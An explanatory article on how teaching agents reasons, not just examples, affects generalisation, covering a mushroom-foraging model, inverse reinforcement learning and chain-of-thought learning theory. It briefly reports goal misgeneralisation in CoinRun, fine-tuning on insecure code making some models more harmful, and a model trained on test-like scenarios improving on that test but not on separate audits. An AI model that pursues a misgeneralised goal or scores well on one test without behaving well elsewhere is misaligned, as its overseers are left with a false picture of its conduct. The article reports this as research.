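# Generalisation from rationales: when teaching an agent the reasons helps it in situations it never saw

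## Showing, instructing and explaining: what a learner is given

Generalisation from rationales means teaching an agent reasons as well as examples of right action, to prepare it for situations that its training did not include. The agent may be a child, a robot, a game-playing program or a language model. This matters when a teacher cannot foresee every situation the agent will meet. Psychologists, machine-learning researchers and people who work on AI alignment (making AI systems act as their developers and users intend) have all studied it.

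*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) uses mushroom foraging as its example. Suppose a guide takes a novice into the woods and picks a spotted red mushroom at the first patch. The novice then walks on alone to a second patch, which has a plain red mushroom, a spotted green one and a striped blue one. Copying the guide doesn't help there, because none of the mushrooms is both spotted and red. In the paper's model, a learner whose instructed mushroom is missing picks at random. If the guide had added "spotted ones are good", the novice could have used that advice to choose the spotted green one, though it might still have turned out badly, for example if green mushrooms were poisonous with or without spots.

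### From "which action" to "why"

A state is the situation in which an agent must choose, here a patch and the mushrooms in it. An unseen state is one absent from the agent's training. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities of actions, to each state. A reward function is a rule that assigns a value to each action or outcome. An agent that has the reward function can work out a policy for itself. In a one-off choice, such as picking a mushroom, it takes the action with the highest reward. When actions have later consequences, it also needs to know what each action leads to, so that it can add up the future rewards. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard methods for this.

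A demonstration shows the right action in a particular state. An instruction specifies which action to take and applies slightly more widely, to every state that offers the action. Behavioural teaching uses only demonstrations or instructions and gives no reasons. A description gives information about the world or about what is valuable, but names no action. A rationale explains why an action is right by linking the state to a goal, a cause or a principle. The table runs from "which action" at the top to "why" at the bottom.

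| Form of teaching | In the woods | Names an action? | Gives a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The guide picks the spotted red mushroom | Yes, in one state | No |
| Instruction | "Pick the spotted red one" | Yes, wherever one grows | No |
| Description | "Spotted ones are good" | No | Supplies material for one |
| Rationale | "Pick that one, because spots mark the edible kind" | Yes | Yes |

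Descriptions and rationales overlap, and researchers distinguish them differently. In *Tell me why!*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) define an explanation as a string of words that relates a situation, the agent's behaviour and the abstract structure of the task. Their example is that turning on the oven heats it up, to prepare for baking. They also count a description as an explanation when it picks out properties that matter to the task, so "the oven is silver" would qualify only if the colour mattered. A description still differs from a rationale in that it need not mention any action, so the learner has to work out what it implies for action, whereas a rationale explains this for one case and the learner has to extend it to others.

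How much the choice of teaching matters depends on the horizon, the number of decisions a learner will make after being taught once. If a guide stays at the novice's side, pointing is enough. In the foraging model, instructions do better at short horizons and descriptions at longer ones. Sumers and colleagues also note that a speaker can refer to absent things. The guide can warn against a deadly species that grows in neither patch, which is hard to do by demonstration.

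### Many rules fit the same actions

The guide's one pick fits many rules: take spotted ones, take red ones, take only ones that are both, or take whatever grows nearest the path. These rules lead to the same pick at the first patch but to different picks at the second. More demonstrations rule out some of the rules but may still leave more than one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studied methods that infer a reward function from expert demonstrations and similar data, and found that several reward functions often fit equally well even with unlimited data. This is sometimes harmless, because all the remaining reward functions may lead to the same outcome in a given application, a possibility that the analysis in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*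 (2024) allows for. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) reports that the ambiguity caused problems in practice when researchers tried to use an inferred reward function in a new environment.

The video game CoinRun gives a clean example. The player runs from left to right, past enemies and obstacles, to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent by trial and error on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, and then moved the coin. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, as competent as before and in pursuit of the wrong thing. The coin and the end of the level are confounded features: they always occur together in training, so behaviour cannot show which one matters. A level with the coin in the middle is out-of-distribution, which means that it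 comes from a different range of situations than the training data. (Test cases from the same range as the training data are in-distribution, or familiar.)

More varied examples can also correct this problem, without reasons. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment with training coins scattered over the last fifth of the level. The agent learned to go for the coin wherever it lay, including places where no training coin had been. Teaching by reasons is therefore useful where a teacher cannot think of the right variation or lacks the resources to provide it.

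When several rules fit the training examples equally well, the learner's own bias determines which one it adopts. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, imagine training a network to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. The rules "cat or dog" and "cat or dog, but swap the answers if that pixel is yellow" both fit every training photograph, and a network can represent them about equally easily, but they give opposite answers when the pixel is yellow. Nobody seriously expects a working network to adopt the swapping rule. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that success in such cases depends on which hypotheses the learning algorithm favours as defaults.

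A learner that prefers simple rules, an obvious default, may not learn the intended one. In an example from *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a learner must recognise rings on which two marked points sit exactly opposite each other. Every negative example in training consists of two separate rings with one point on each. The rule "the two points are connected" is simpler than the intended rule and fits all the training data, but it wrongly accepts a ring on which the points sit close together.

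Real networks differ in which rule they learn by default. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to judge strings of brackets. One possible rule was that the numbers of opening and closing brackets match, and another was that the brackets nest properly. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On strings such as ")(", where the counts match but the nesting is wrong, some models judged by the counts and others by the nesting, while a few went by the first bracket alone. Networks with a single layer never learned the nesting rule. Among deeper networks, the rule they learned varied with the random seed and with weight decay, a training setting that keeps the network's weights small.

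Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found a similar spread among models that had already been through general training. They trained 278 models, differing only in random seed, on statements about distances and other relations among 5,175 cities. Then they taught each model to compute the angle between lines joining pairs of cities, using examples that never mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere. The median model got 89% right on familiar combinations. Accuracy on mixed ones ranged from 7% to 50%, and the models that failed on these had fitted the familiar task as well as those that succeeded. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), the same further training on insecure code even had opposite effects on different saved stages of one model, making some more inclined to harmful choices elsewhere and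 others slightly safer.

When the training examples fit more than one goal, a reason can supply the information needed to choose between them. Telling the CoinRun agent that the coin is what counts rules out "run to the end" as the goal. This works only if the learner can connect the words with the right features. Sumers and colleagues assume that speaker and listener already share the meanings of the words, whereas the agents that Lampinen and colleagues trained had no prior knowledge of language and had to learn it along with the task.

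### How examples and reasons enter training

Behaviour cloning trains a network to imitate a demonstrator. The network takes in the state as numbers and outputs a probability for each action. Over many passes through the examples, training adjusts the network's weights to make the demonstrator's actions more probable. It minimises the sum of −log π(*a* | *s*) over the demonstrated pairs of state *s* and action *a*, where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability of *a* in *s* under the policy. The sum doesn't cover how bad the other actions would have been, or any states outside the demonstrations. A cloned policy also tends to reach such states through its own errors. For example, a robot that grips a cup slightly off-centre may end up in a position that no demonstrator was ever in, and make a larger mistake from there. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists this gap as a limitation of every variant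 of the method, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) covers how the errors compound. One standard repair, which is still behavioural teaching, has the expert label the states that the learner actually visits.

A language model is a network that assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In pretraining, developers train it to predict a vast body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to reproduce given responses. A pretrained model might continue "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals, and fine-tuning teaches it to answer. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is the same as in pretraining, except that developers mask the prompt tokens so that the model learns to predict only the response. This is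 behaviour cloning with the prompt as the state and the response as the action. The model therefore learns to write rationales that appear in the training responses, but only to use those that appear in the prompts.

A teacher can supply the rationale as input, next to the state. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) treat an explanation as whatever a person would answer to "Why does data point x have label y?" They saw two difficulties with using explanations as input: somebody has to provide one at the moment of use, and explanations that people write often reveal the answer. Their solution was to have the system look up explanations of earlier examples.

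An agent can also learn to predict the rationale. Lampinen and colleagues gave their agent an extra output, trained to predict the explanation, alongside the output that chose actions. The hope is that the features the network learns for predicting explanations will also help it choose actions. The agent needs no explanations after training. In their tasks, predicting explanations helped but receiving them as input did not, which they suggest is probably because an agent can more easily ignore an input. However, the two outputs may not share features. Hase and Bansal found it surprising and possibly concerning that language models had learned to generate coherent explanations without any effect on their task performance.

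A model can also write the rationale before the answer, so that the answer depends on it. Chain-of-thought supervision teaches this by training the model on the intermediate reasoning steps as well as the final answer. A rationale that comes after the answer cannot influence that answer when the model is in use, although training on it may still change the weights.

Finally, the reasons can be given in separate documents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses synthetic document fine-tuning. This is further training on machine-written documents that state facts or values, rather than on example conversations. Some documents discuss Claude's constitution, the company's account of the character and values it wants the model to have. Others are stories about AI systems that behave well. A short round of ordinary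 chat training then adapts the model to conversation. The stories are also demonstrations of a sort, so they blur the line between reasons and examples.

### Three claims about rationales

Work on rationales often fails to separate claims that need different evidence. One is that rationales speed up learning. Lampinen and colleagues found this in a simple two-dimensional world where the agent had to pick the odd object out of four. One kind of explanation was enough for the agent to learn the task, and a second kind made learning substantially faster. But an agent that learns faster could still generalise wrongly to a new situation, for example by running past the coin.

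Up to 2021, there was poor support for another claim, that rationales raise scores on familiar cases. Hase and Bansal designed an artificial task in which explanations carried needed information. Accuracy was above 95% when the model could look up the explanations and below 65% without them. But they found no gain on three existing datasets with human explanations. They suspect that on some tasks people can only tell a model things it already knows or could infer. That is a good reason to expect little gain on familiar cases, where the examples may already settle the answers, but not on cases where the examples support more than one answer equally well.

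Rationales are claimed to improve behaviour in unseen states, so high scores close to the training data are weak evidence for the claim. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to behave well in scenarios that resembled one of their tests, which reduced bad behaviour on that test but not on separate audits. A clean experiment gives two groups of learners the same demonstrated actions and adds the reasons for only one group. It then tests both groups in states where the candidate rules prescribe different actions, and repeats the training several times per group. Yang and Park got a sevenfold spread from the random seed alone, so a single model trained with reasons outperforming a single model trained without them is very weak evidence that the reasons helped.

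## Telling an agent what to do versus what is valuable: a model with numbers

In the foraging story, "take the spotted red one" helps at the first patch, and "spotted ones are good" helps at later patches. How much later depends on what each mushroom is worth and on what the novice does when the advice doesn't apply. Sumers and colleagues specified both in a mathematical model small enough to work through by hand.

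Each mushroom has a colour and a texture, and its reward is the sum of their values. This gives *R*(*a*) = *w* · φ(*a*), where φ(*a*) is a list of ones and zeros that records which features mushroom *a* has, and *w* lists the value of each feature. Only the guide knows *w*. The guide sees the first patch, makes one remark and leaves. The novice then picks one mushroom in each of *H* patches, where *H* is the horizon. Later patches are random and don't depend on the novice's earlier picks.

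Models of this family usually assume that a speaker wants the listener to hold accurate beliefs. Here the speaker wants the listener to eat well, and so chooses the remark with the highest average reward per patch:

*U* = (1/*H*) × present + (1 − 1/*H*) × future

"Present" is the novice's expected reward in the first patch, and "future" is the expected reward in a randomly drawn later patch. Only the first patch counts at *H* = 1, and it has a tenth of the weight at *H* = 10.

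A literal listener takes the remark at face value. After an instruction, this listener picks the named mushroom if the patch has it, and otherwise picks uniformly at random from the mushrooms on offer. Before any description, the listener considers −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally likely for every feature, so it expects each feature to be worth 0. A description such as "blue is −2" changes only the listener's belief about that feature, so it then expects every blue mushroom to be worth −2 and every other mushroom to be worth 0.

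### The mushrooms in numbers

Suppose the features have the values shown in the margins of this table. Each cell gives the reward for one of the nine mushrooms.

| | Spotted (+1) | Solid (0) | Striped (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green (+2) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red (0) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Blue (−2) | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Each patch has three different mushrooms, so there are 84 possible patches. A forager who knew all the values and always took the best mushroom would average 1.75, the maximum Sumers and colleagues report. The first patch has a spotted red (+1), a solid blue (−2) and a striped blue (−3).

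The example simplifies the paper in one respect. Sumers and colleagues use a softmax listener, who picks each mushroom with a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected reward). With their setting of β = 3, this listener usually picks the mushroom with the highest expected reward but sometimes picks a worse one. The listener below always picks the highest, choosing at random among ties.

The instruction "take spotted red" brings the novice a reward of 1 in the first patch. Spotted red also grows in 28 of the 84 possible later patches, where it again brings 1. In the other 56, the novice picks at random from mushrooms whose average value is −0.125. The average future reward is therefore (28 × 1 + 56 × −0.125) / 84 = 0.25.

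After hearing "blue is −2", the novice avoids both blue mushrooms in the first patch and again gets 1. In later patches the novice picks at random among those that aren't blue, and the six red and green mushrooms are worth 1 on average. One of the 84 patches is all blue and brings −2, so the future reward is (83 × 1 − 2) / 84 = 0.96.

"Green is +2" is useless at the first patch, which has no green mushroom, so the novice picks at random and can expect −1.33. But 64 of the 84 later patches contain a green mushroom, and the green mushrooms are worth 2 on average. The remaining 20 patches bring −1 on average, so the future reward is (64 × 2 − 20) / 84 = 1.29.

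Putting these numbers into the formula for *U* gives the average reward per patch at different horizons.

| Horizon *H* | "Take spotted red" | "Blue is −2" | "Green is +2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.33 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 1.15 |

The instruction ties with the blue description at *H* = 1 and does worse once there is a second patch. With the green description, the novice gets 2.33 less at the first patch than with the blue one but 0.32 more at each later patch, so the green description overtakes the blue one only after eight later patches. The softmax listener occasionally makes mistakes, so "blue is −2" brings only 0.98 at the first patch and the instruction wins narrowly at *H* = 1. The lead still changes at *H* = 2 and *H* = 9.

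Spotted red is a mediocre mushroom, but even the best instruction for later patches, "take spotted green", averages only 0.75 there, below both descriptions of colour. Any one mushroom grows in a third of the patches, while any one colour appears in about three quarters of them, which explains most of the horizon result.

Sumers and colleagues repeated the exercise for all 84 first patches and found the same pattern. The 99 people who played the guide in their experiment also moved from instructions towards descriptions as the horizon grew. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), a shorter version of the work, reports simulations in which speakers who could use either kind of remark used only descriptions once the horizon exceeded two.

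The result depends on which mushrooms are available. If a patch displayed all nine, a novice told "take spotted green" would get 3, while one told "green is +2" would choose among three green mushrooms and average 2. Consistent with this, Sumers and colleagues found that speakers favour instructions more when the listener has more options.

The advantage of describing also depends on which mushrooms grow in the later patches. If none of them are green, "Green is +2" leaves the novice picking at random, for an average of −1 per patch, and is not worth saying at any horizon. The blue description averages −0.1 and the instruction −0.2, so most of the advantage of describing disappears. A description carries over to unseen states only if the feature it describes varies there. A guide who knows the value of every feature can therefore still give useless advice by misjudging which patches the novice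 will visit.

### Reading the teacher's purpose

A literal listener ignores a good deal of information. If the guide points out the spotted red mushroom when the alternatives are both blue, then spotted red is presumably better than either, which tells the novice something about red and blue. A pragmatic listener draws such conclusions by working backwards from the speaker's choice. For each possible reward function *w* and horizon *H*, this listener asks how likely a helpful guide would have been to make the remark in the first patch *s*, and then applies Bayes' rule:

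*P*(*w* | *s*, remark) ∝ Σ over *H* of *P*(remark | *w*, *s*, *H*) × *P*(*H*) × *P*(*w*)

The model sums over *H* because the novice doesn't know how far ahead the guide was thinking. The kind of remark is a clue, because helpful guides give instructions when they are thinking only of the present patch and descriptions when they are thinking further ahead. After the instruction "take spotted red", the listener in Sumers and colleagues' model infers a short horizon and draws cautious conclusions about the features. After a description that picks out the same mushroom, the listener infers a longer horizon and concludes that spots in particular are valuable.

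A novice can learn the wrong lesson from an instruction by assuming that the guide is thinking further ahead than they are. A guide who could only give instructions, and who wanted to help at many later patches, would name the best of all nine mushrooms. If the novice assumes this is what the guide means by "take spotted red", when the guide means only the present patch, the novice will conclude that red is the best colour and later pass over green mushrooms to get red ones. In simulations, Sumers and colleagues paired a speaker who cared only about the present patch with listeners who assumed longer horizons. These listeners overgeneralised and did worse than a literal listener. Listeners who treated the horizon as unknown avoided the problem but drew weaker conclusions.

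The same danger arises when a robot learns from demonstrations. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) describe a robot that has to learn whether walking on grass is allowed, given that pavement is. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking somewhere uses grass or pavement equally often, while a person who is trying to teach the robot always uses grass. Suppose the robot starts from even odds and sees someone use the pavement. If it assumes the person is just walking, it still gives a one in three chance that grass is allowed. If it assumes the person is teaching, it rules grass out, because a teacher would have used grass if it were allowed. That certainty is unjustified if the person was in fact just walking, since they would have used the pavement half the time even if grass were allowed.

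Milli and Dragan prove that when person and robot share the same payoff, a robot that takes a teacher literally never does worse than one that mistakes an ordinary person for a teacher. Let *H*₀ be a person who acts without trying to teach, and *R*₀ the robot that responds best to *H*₀. Let *H*₁ be a person who has adjusted to *R*₀ in order to teach it, and *R*₁ the robot that responds best to *H*₁. The pair (*H*₁, *R*₀), in which the robot takes a teacher literally, does at least as well as (*H*₀, *R*₀), because the person changed only to improve the result. And (*H*₀, *R*₀) does at least as well as (*H*₀, *R*₁), in which the robot mistakes an ordinary person for a teacher, because *R*₀ is the best response to *H*₀.

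They also tested both robots on demonstrations from 60 people in a grid world where some tiles took away points. Even when the experimenters had asked people to teach, the literal robot inferred the rewards slightly more accurately, although the difference was within the noise. Part of the reason is that the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of those asked to teach. The rest behaved more like people who were just trying to score.

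Milli and Dragan found that it made no difference when a robot estimated how much each person was teaching, much as the pragmatic listener estimates the horizon. They also show that a model can predict people's behaviour better and still be worse for inferring what they value. Sumers and colleagues had more success estimating the horizon from language. A likely reason is that a guide's choice between instructing and describing reveals something about the guide's purpose, while a walk across the grass looks the same whether or not the person is teaching.

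### Whether a reward function carries further than a policy

The idea that values transfer to new situations better than actions do is older than the mushroom model. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to recover a reward function from observed behaviour. They preferred the reward function to the policy because, as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

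The foraging example shows why this is plausible. A complete policy is a table with 84 entries, one for each patch, while the reward function is six numbers. If patches started to hold four mushrooms instead of three, the table would have no entries for the new patches, but the agent could still use the six numbers to pick the best mushroom every time. Arora and Doshi (2018) make a similar point in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* about agents whose actions have consequences. Even a small change in how noisy the environment is can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function remains valid and at most needs extending to new states.

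That is a good argument about the true reward function, but a learner that only watches has to infer a reward function from behaviour. As Ng and Russell recognised, many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. A function that gives zero for everything always fits, because it makes every action equally good.

A subtler ambiguity causes much of the trouble with transfer. Suppose an expert is walking home through a wood, and the path north from the gate leads to an oak and then to the expert's hut. Suppose we also add to the true reward function a bonus of 0.9 for walking north at the gate and a penalty of 1 for being at the oak. The expert discounts each step by a factor of 0.9, so from the gate the penalty one step later counts as 0.9 and exactly cancels the bonus. The expert's best route is the same with or without the addition, so watching the expert in this wood cannot reveal whether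 it is there. Now suppose the north path loops back to the gate instead. An agent with the altered reward function can walk the loop forever, collecting the bonus each time and never reaching the oak, where it would incur the penalty.

This is an instance of potential shaping. In general, choose any number *v*(*s*) for each state *s* and add to the reward for action *a* the quantity

γ × (expected *v* of the next state, given *s* and *a*) − *v*(*s*)

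where γ is the discount factor. Summed over a whole journey, the additions cancel down to a single term that depends only on the starting state, so they can't favour one policy over another. But the expectation in the formula uses the transition law, the rule that gives the probability of each next state. When the transition law changes, the additions no longer cancel. Changing γ has the same effect.

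*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that, in its framework, an inferred reward function cannot be guaranteed to work under arbitrary new transition laws or discount factors, while a guarantee for new starting states follows automatically. The function therefore covers some unseen states, namely those the agent reaches by starting somewhere else in the same world. Guaranteeing that the agent will do well when the world itself behaves differently requires more than an inferred reward function.

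### What it takes for an inferred reward to transfer

One remedy is to watch experts with the same goal in two different environments. An addition that cancels out in one wood will usually not cancel out in another, so fewer wrong reward functions can explain both experts' behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) worked out when this is enough in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

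They assume an expert who takes every action some of the time and better actions more often. How often the expert takes a worse action then shows how much worse it is, which rules out the all-zero reward function and leaves potential shaping as the only ambiguity. Earlier researchers had shown that, under this assumption, two environments are enough to determine the reward function up to a constant if the environments' transition laws satisfy an algebraic condition and the learner knows both experts' policies exactly.

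Real learners see a limited number of demonstrations, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a small example to show that the algebraic condition is then not enough. There are two states, and the expert wants to be in state 1. In one environment, the next state is state 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the expert does. In the other, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. The condition holds however small β is. But because actions have almost no effect in either environment, the expert acts almost at random in both, and a reward function that gives more reward for state 0 explains this behaviour almost as well as the true one. An agent that adopts that reward function will do very badly in a new environment where actions matter.

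The two environments therefore have to differ by enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference by an angle θ between the sets of additions that each environment would hide. The hidden sets always have the constants in common, and θ is the smallest angle between what remains. If both experts come within ε̂ of the optimum according to the inferred reward function, then an agent that uses it in any new environment comes within

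ε̂ / (*c* × sin²(θ/2))

of the optimum according to the true one, where *c* depends on the problem. The angle has a large effect. Reducing θ from 60 degrees to 6 makes the guarantee about 90 times weaker. The constant *c* can also be very small, so the inferred function may have to fit the experts extremely closely before the guarantee means much. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that theirs is a worst-case bound and may be improvable.

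For a learner with only one expert, the proven guarantee is weaker. The inferred reward function transfers to environments whose transition laws are close enough to those of the original, and the possible error grows with the difference between them. More demonstrations from the original environment don't remove that part of the error.

Their simulation results match the theory. Two experts crossed a grid, one with the wind blowing north and the other with it blowing east. The learner was then tested with the wind blowing south, or with no wind and scrambled controls. The stronger the wind during the demonstrations, the more the two experts' environments differed, and the better the inferred reward function worked in the new ones.

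### Choosing where to watch

If watching an expert in different environments helps, the learner has to choose which ones. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) developed a way to do this for small worlds in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner has a fixed menu of environments and can ask for an expert demonstration in any of them. It first goes through the menu in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward function. It then asks for demonstrations where the expert's behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward function it still knows poorly.

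Villin and colleagues prove that the error across the menu shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. For environments outside the menu, the bound has an extra term that never shrinks. If some part of the reward function does not affect the expert's behaviour in any environment on the menu, more demonstrations in those environments cannot reveal it.

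In one test, the learner could choose from 100 random mazes with three possible goals. A version that skipped the initial round did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes that nobody could solve. These were useful because when walls block off every goal but leave open space, the expert wanders at random, which shows that the squares within reach are all equally worthless.

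Another test used randomly generated worlds with 20 states and five actions. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations and then faced 1,000 new environments. The table gives the largest shortfall from the optimum, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. In an "evenly diverse" menu, all ten environments differ from one another to a similar degree. In an "unevenly diverse" menu, some are near-duplicates and others are distinct.

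| What the learner did | Evenly diverse menu | Unevenly diverse menu |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred rewards, chose environments (no initial round) | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Inferred rewards, took environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferred rewards from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Cloned behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

The last two rows fit the older claim poorly. With demonstrations from a single environment, inferring a reward function did worse in unseen environments than copying the expert's actions. It did better only when the learner had seen demonstrations in several environments, and the size of the advantage depended on which environments those were.

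These results come from worlds small enough to tabulate, with computed experts whose level of randomness the learner knew. With human experts, a learner has to assume some link between what people value and what they do. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that the usual assumptions are known to be wrong in places. For example, most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate per step, while behavioural research suggests that people discount steeply at first and less steeply later. A learner that assumes the wrong link can misjudge people's values even from good data.

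A true description avoids much of this. A novice who is told "Green is +2" learns what green mushrooms are worth even if the guide never walks through a patch where one grows. In the analysis by Villin and colleagues, no number of demonstrations from the wrong environments could provide that sort of information. So the evidence that inferred rewards transfer poorly doesn't show that stated rewards also transfer poorly. If anything, it strengthens the case for telling over showing.

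### What the mushroom model takes for granted

The case for descriptions depends on generous assumptions, including that the guide and the novice mean the same things by their words. If the novice confuses green with blue, "Green is +2" sends it to blue mushrooms, and the future reward drops from 1.29 to −1.29. The same confusion over "take spotted green" reduces the future reward from 0.75 to −0.25, which is less than half as large a drop. Descriptions apply in more situations than instructions do, so a misunderstood description does harm in more places. Learners that have to work out the meaning of words from experience, or that only loosely understand an abstract word such as "fair", are exposed to this risk in a way that the model's novice is not.

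The description also has to be true, but a speaker in the model who cares only about the listener's reward will exaggerate. With the softmax listener, the true remark "spotted is +1" brings a reward of 0.68 at the first patch, while the false remark "spotted is +2" brings 0.98, because exaggeration makes the listener less likely to pick a worse mushroom. A novice who believes the false remark and later learns that green is worth 2 will think a spotted red mushroom is as good as a solid green one, when it is worth half as much. In the experiment by Sumers and colleagues, people mostly told the truth even where exaggerating would have increased the reward, and the researchers suggest adding that preference to the model of the speaker.

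Finally, the novice must turn values into actions, which is easy for a single pick but much harder when rewards lie many steps away. A walker told of a warm hut beyond the ridge still has to find the way, and "take the left fork" may help more if the walker has no map. The guarantees for inferred rewards also depend on this ability, because they apply to an agent that finds the best policy anew in each environment. Sumers and colleagues expect that longer tasks will require a model of how the learner plans, and perhaps descriptions of what actions lead to as well as what is valuable.

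## How much a reason rules out: results from learning theory

When the guide picks a spotted red mushroom and adds "spotted ones are good", the remark rules out "take red ones", a rule that fits the pick just as well. Learning theory can measure how much a reason rules out, and therefore how many fewer examples the learner needs. The oldest work on this question concerns learners that know enough to work out the reason themselves.

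### One example and a theory

In the 1980s several groups wrote programs that generalised from a single example by explaining it. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) set out a method that covered many of them. A program using this method starts with a theory of its subject (a set of facts and if-then rules), a definition of the concept it has to learn, and one example. It proves from the theory that the example meets the definition. Then it keeps only the features that the proof used and works out how far they could vary without breaking the proof.

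In the textbook case, a program learns to recognise cups. By definition, a cup is an open vessel that is stable and liftable. A vision system detects shapes, not functions, so the program has to restate this definition in terms of visible features. Its theory has three rules: a light object with a handle is liftable, an object with a flat bottom is stable, and an object with an upward-pointing hollow is an open vessel. The program then gets one cup, which has a certain colour and belongs to someone called Edgar. The proof that this object is a cup uses its lightness, handle, flat bottom and hollow, but not its colour or owner. The program therefore concludes that anything light with a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-pointing hollow is a cup.

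A program that only looked for similarities between examples would have to see cups with other colours and owners before it could ignore colour and owner. It would have even more trouble with another of Mitchell and colleagues' examples, a box that sits safely on an end table. From the theory that lighter things can go on heavier ones, and that an end table weighs 5 units by default, the explaining program derives the condition that the box's volume times its density must be less than 5. A program that tries simple patterns first would have to reject vast numbers of irrelevant ones before it reached that product.

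The learned rule is only as general as the proof. A conical styrofoam cup has no handle, so the rule learned from Edgar's cup doesn't cover it. DeJong and Mooney (1986) complained in *Explanation-Based Learning* that the method often generalises too little, keeping unimportant details of the example. In a sense the learner also finds out nothing new, since its conclusions already followed from its theory. Mitchell and colleagues accept this but point out that the best chess strategy also follows from the rules, and knowing the rules doesn't make someone a good player.

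A wrong theory produces wrong rules. DeJong and Mooney's example is a cup with a suitcase handle, which looks like a small pail. An earlier program would accept it as a cup because it had inferred, partly from a suitcase, that handles make things liftable. But a hand on this handle gets in the way of drinking. Adding "drinkable from" to the definition doesn't solve the problem, because a handle can make the object liftable in a way that stops it being drinkable from, and checking for every such interaction would be far too slow. DeJong and Mooney propose using the rough theory until it fails, then going back through the proof to find the step to repair. In this case, the hand that blocks drinking is there because of the handle, so the faulty step is the one that used the handle to show that the object is liftable. They knew of no program that did this at the time.

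Most real theories are worse than the one about cups. Mitchell and colleagues mention economics, which can't be used to prove that a given share will double in price, and quantum physics, which is fairly complete but useless for deciding whether to put a box on a table. A weak theory can still narrow the search. Economic theory, for example, suggests that a company's cash reserves may affect its share price and that its president's middle initial probably doesn't.

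### Counting the examples a trace saves

Usually the learner has no such theory, so the teacher has to supply the reasons. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) calculated in *CoT Information* how many examples this saves when the reason is a trace, a record of the steps that lead to the answer.

In their setting, a rule *h* takes an input and produces both an answer and a trace. The learner has a set *H* of candidate rules, one of which, *h*\*, is correct. It sees *m* random inputs with the correct answers and traces, and adopts any rule that reproduces all of them. At test time, only wrong answers count as errors.

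A wrong rule survives an example only if it gives the same answer and the same trace as the correct one. The information that separates the two rules is

*I*(*h*\*, *h*) = −log *P*(*h* and *h*\* give the same answer and the same trace)

where log is the natural logarithm. This is 0 if the rules always match and infinite if they never do. The chain-of-thought information, *I*(ε), is the lowest value for any candidate that gets more than a fraction ε of the answers wrong. In other words, it measures how quickly examples expose the bad rule that is hardest to catch. To end up with a rule that gets at most a fraction ε wrong, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner needs no more than

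*m* = (log |*H*| + log(1/δ)) / *I*(ε)

examples, where |*H*| is the number of candidates.

The bound follows from the definition of *I*(ε). A given bad rule matches the correct one on a random example with probability at most *e*^(−*I*(ε)), so it matches on all *m* examples with probability at most *e*^(−*m I*(ε)). There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the probability that any of them matches on all *m* is at most |*H*| *e*^(−*m I*(ε)). Setting this equal to δ and solving for *m* gives the bound.

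Suppose there are 1,024 candidates, and the learner wants at most 1% error with 95% probability. The numerator is log 1,024 + log 20, or 9.93. With answers alone, the standard bound divides this by the error, 0.01, which gives 993 examples. Suppose the learner also sees traces, and every bad rule differs from the correct one in its trace or its answer on half of all inputs. Then *I* is log 2, or 0.69, and 15 examples are enough.

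These are upper bounds, so the comparison might be misleading if the bound for answers alone were very loose. Altabaa and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which shows that most of the gap is real. With fewer than log(1/δ) / *I*(ε) examples, some bad rule still fits them all with probability at least δ. In the example, this threshold is about 300 examples for answers alone and four with traces.

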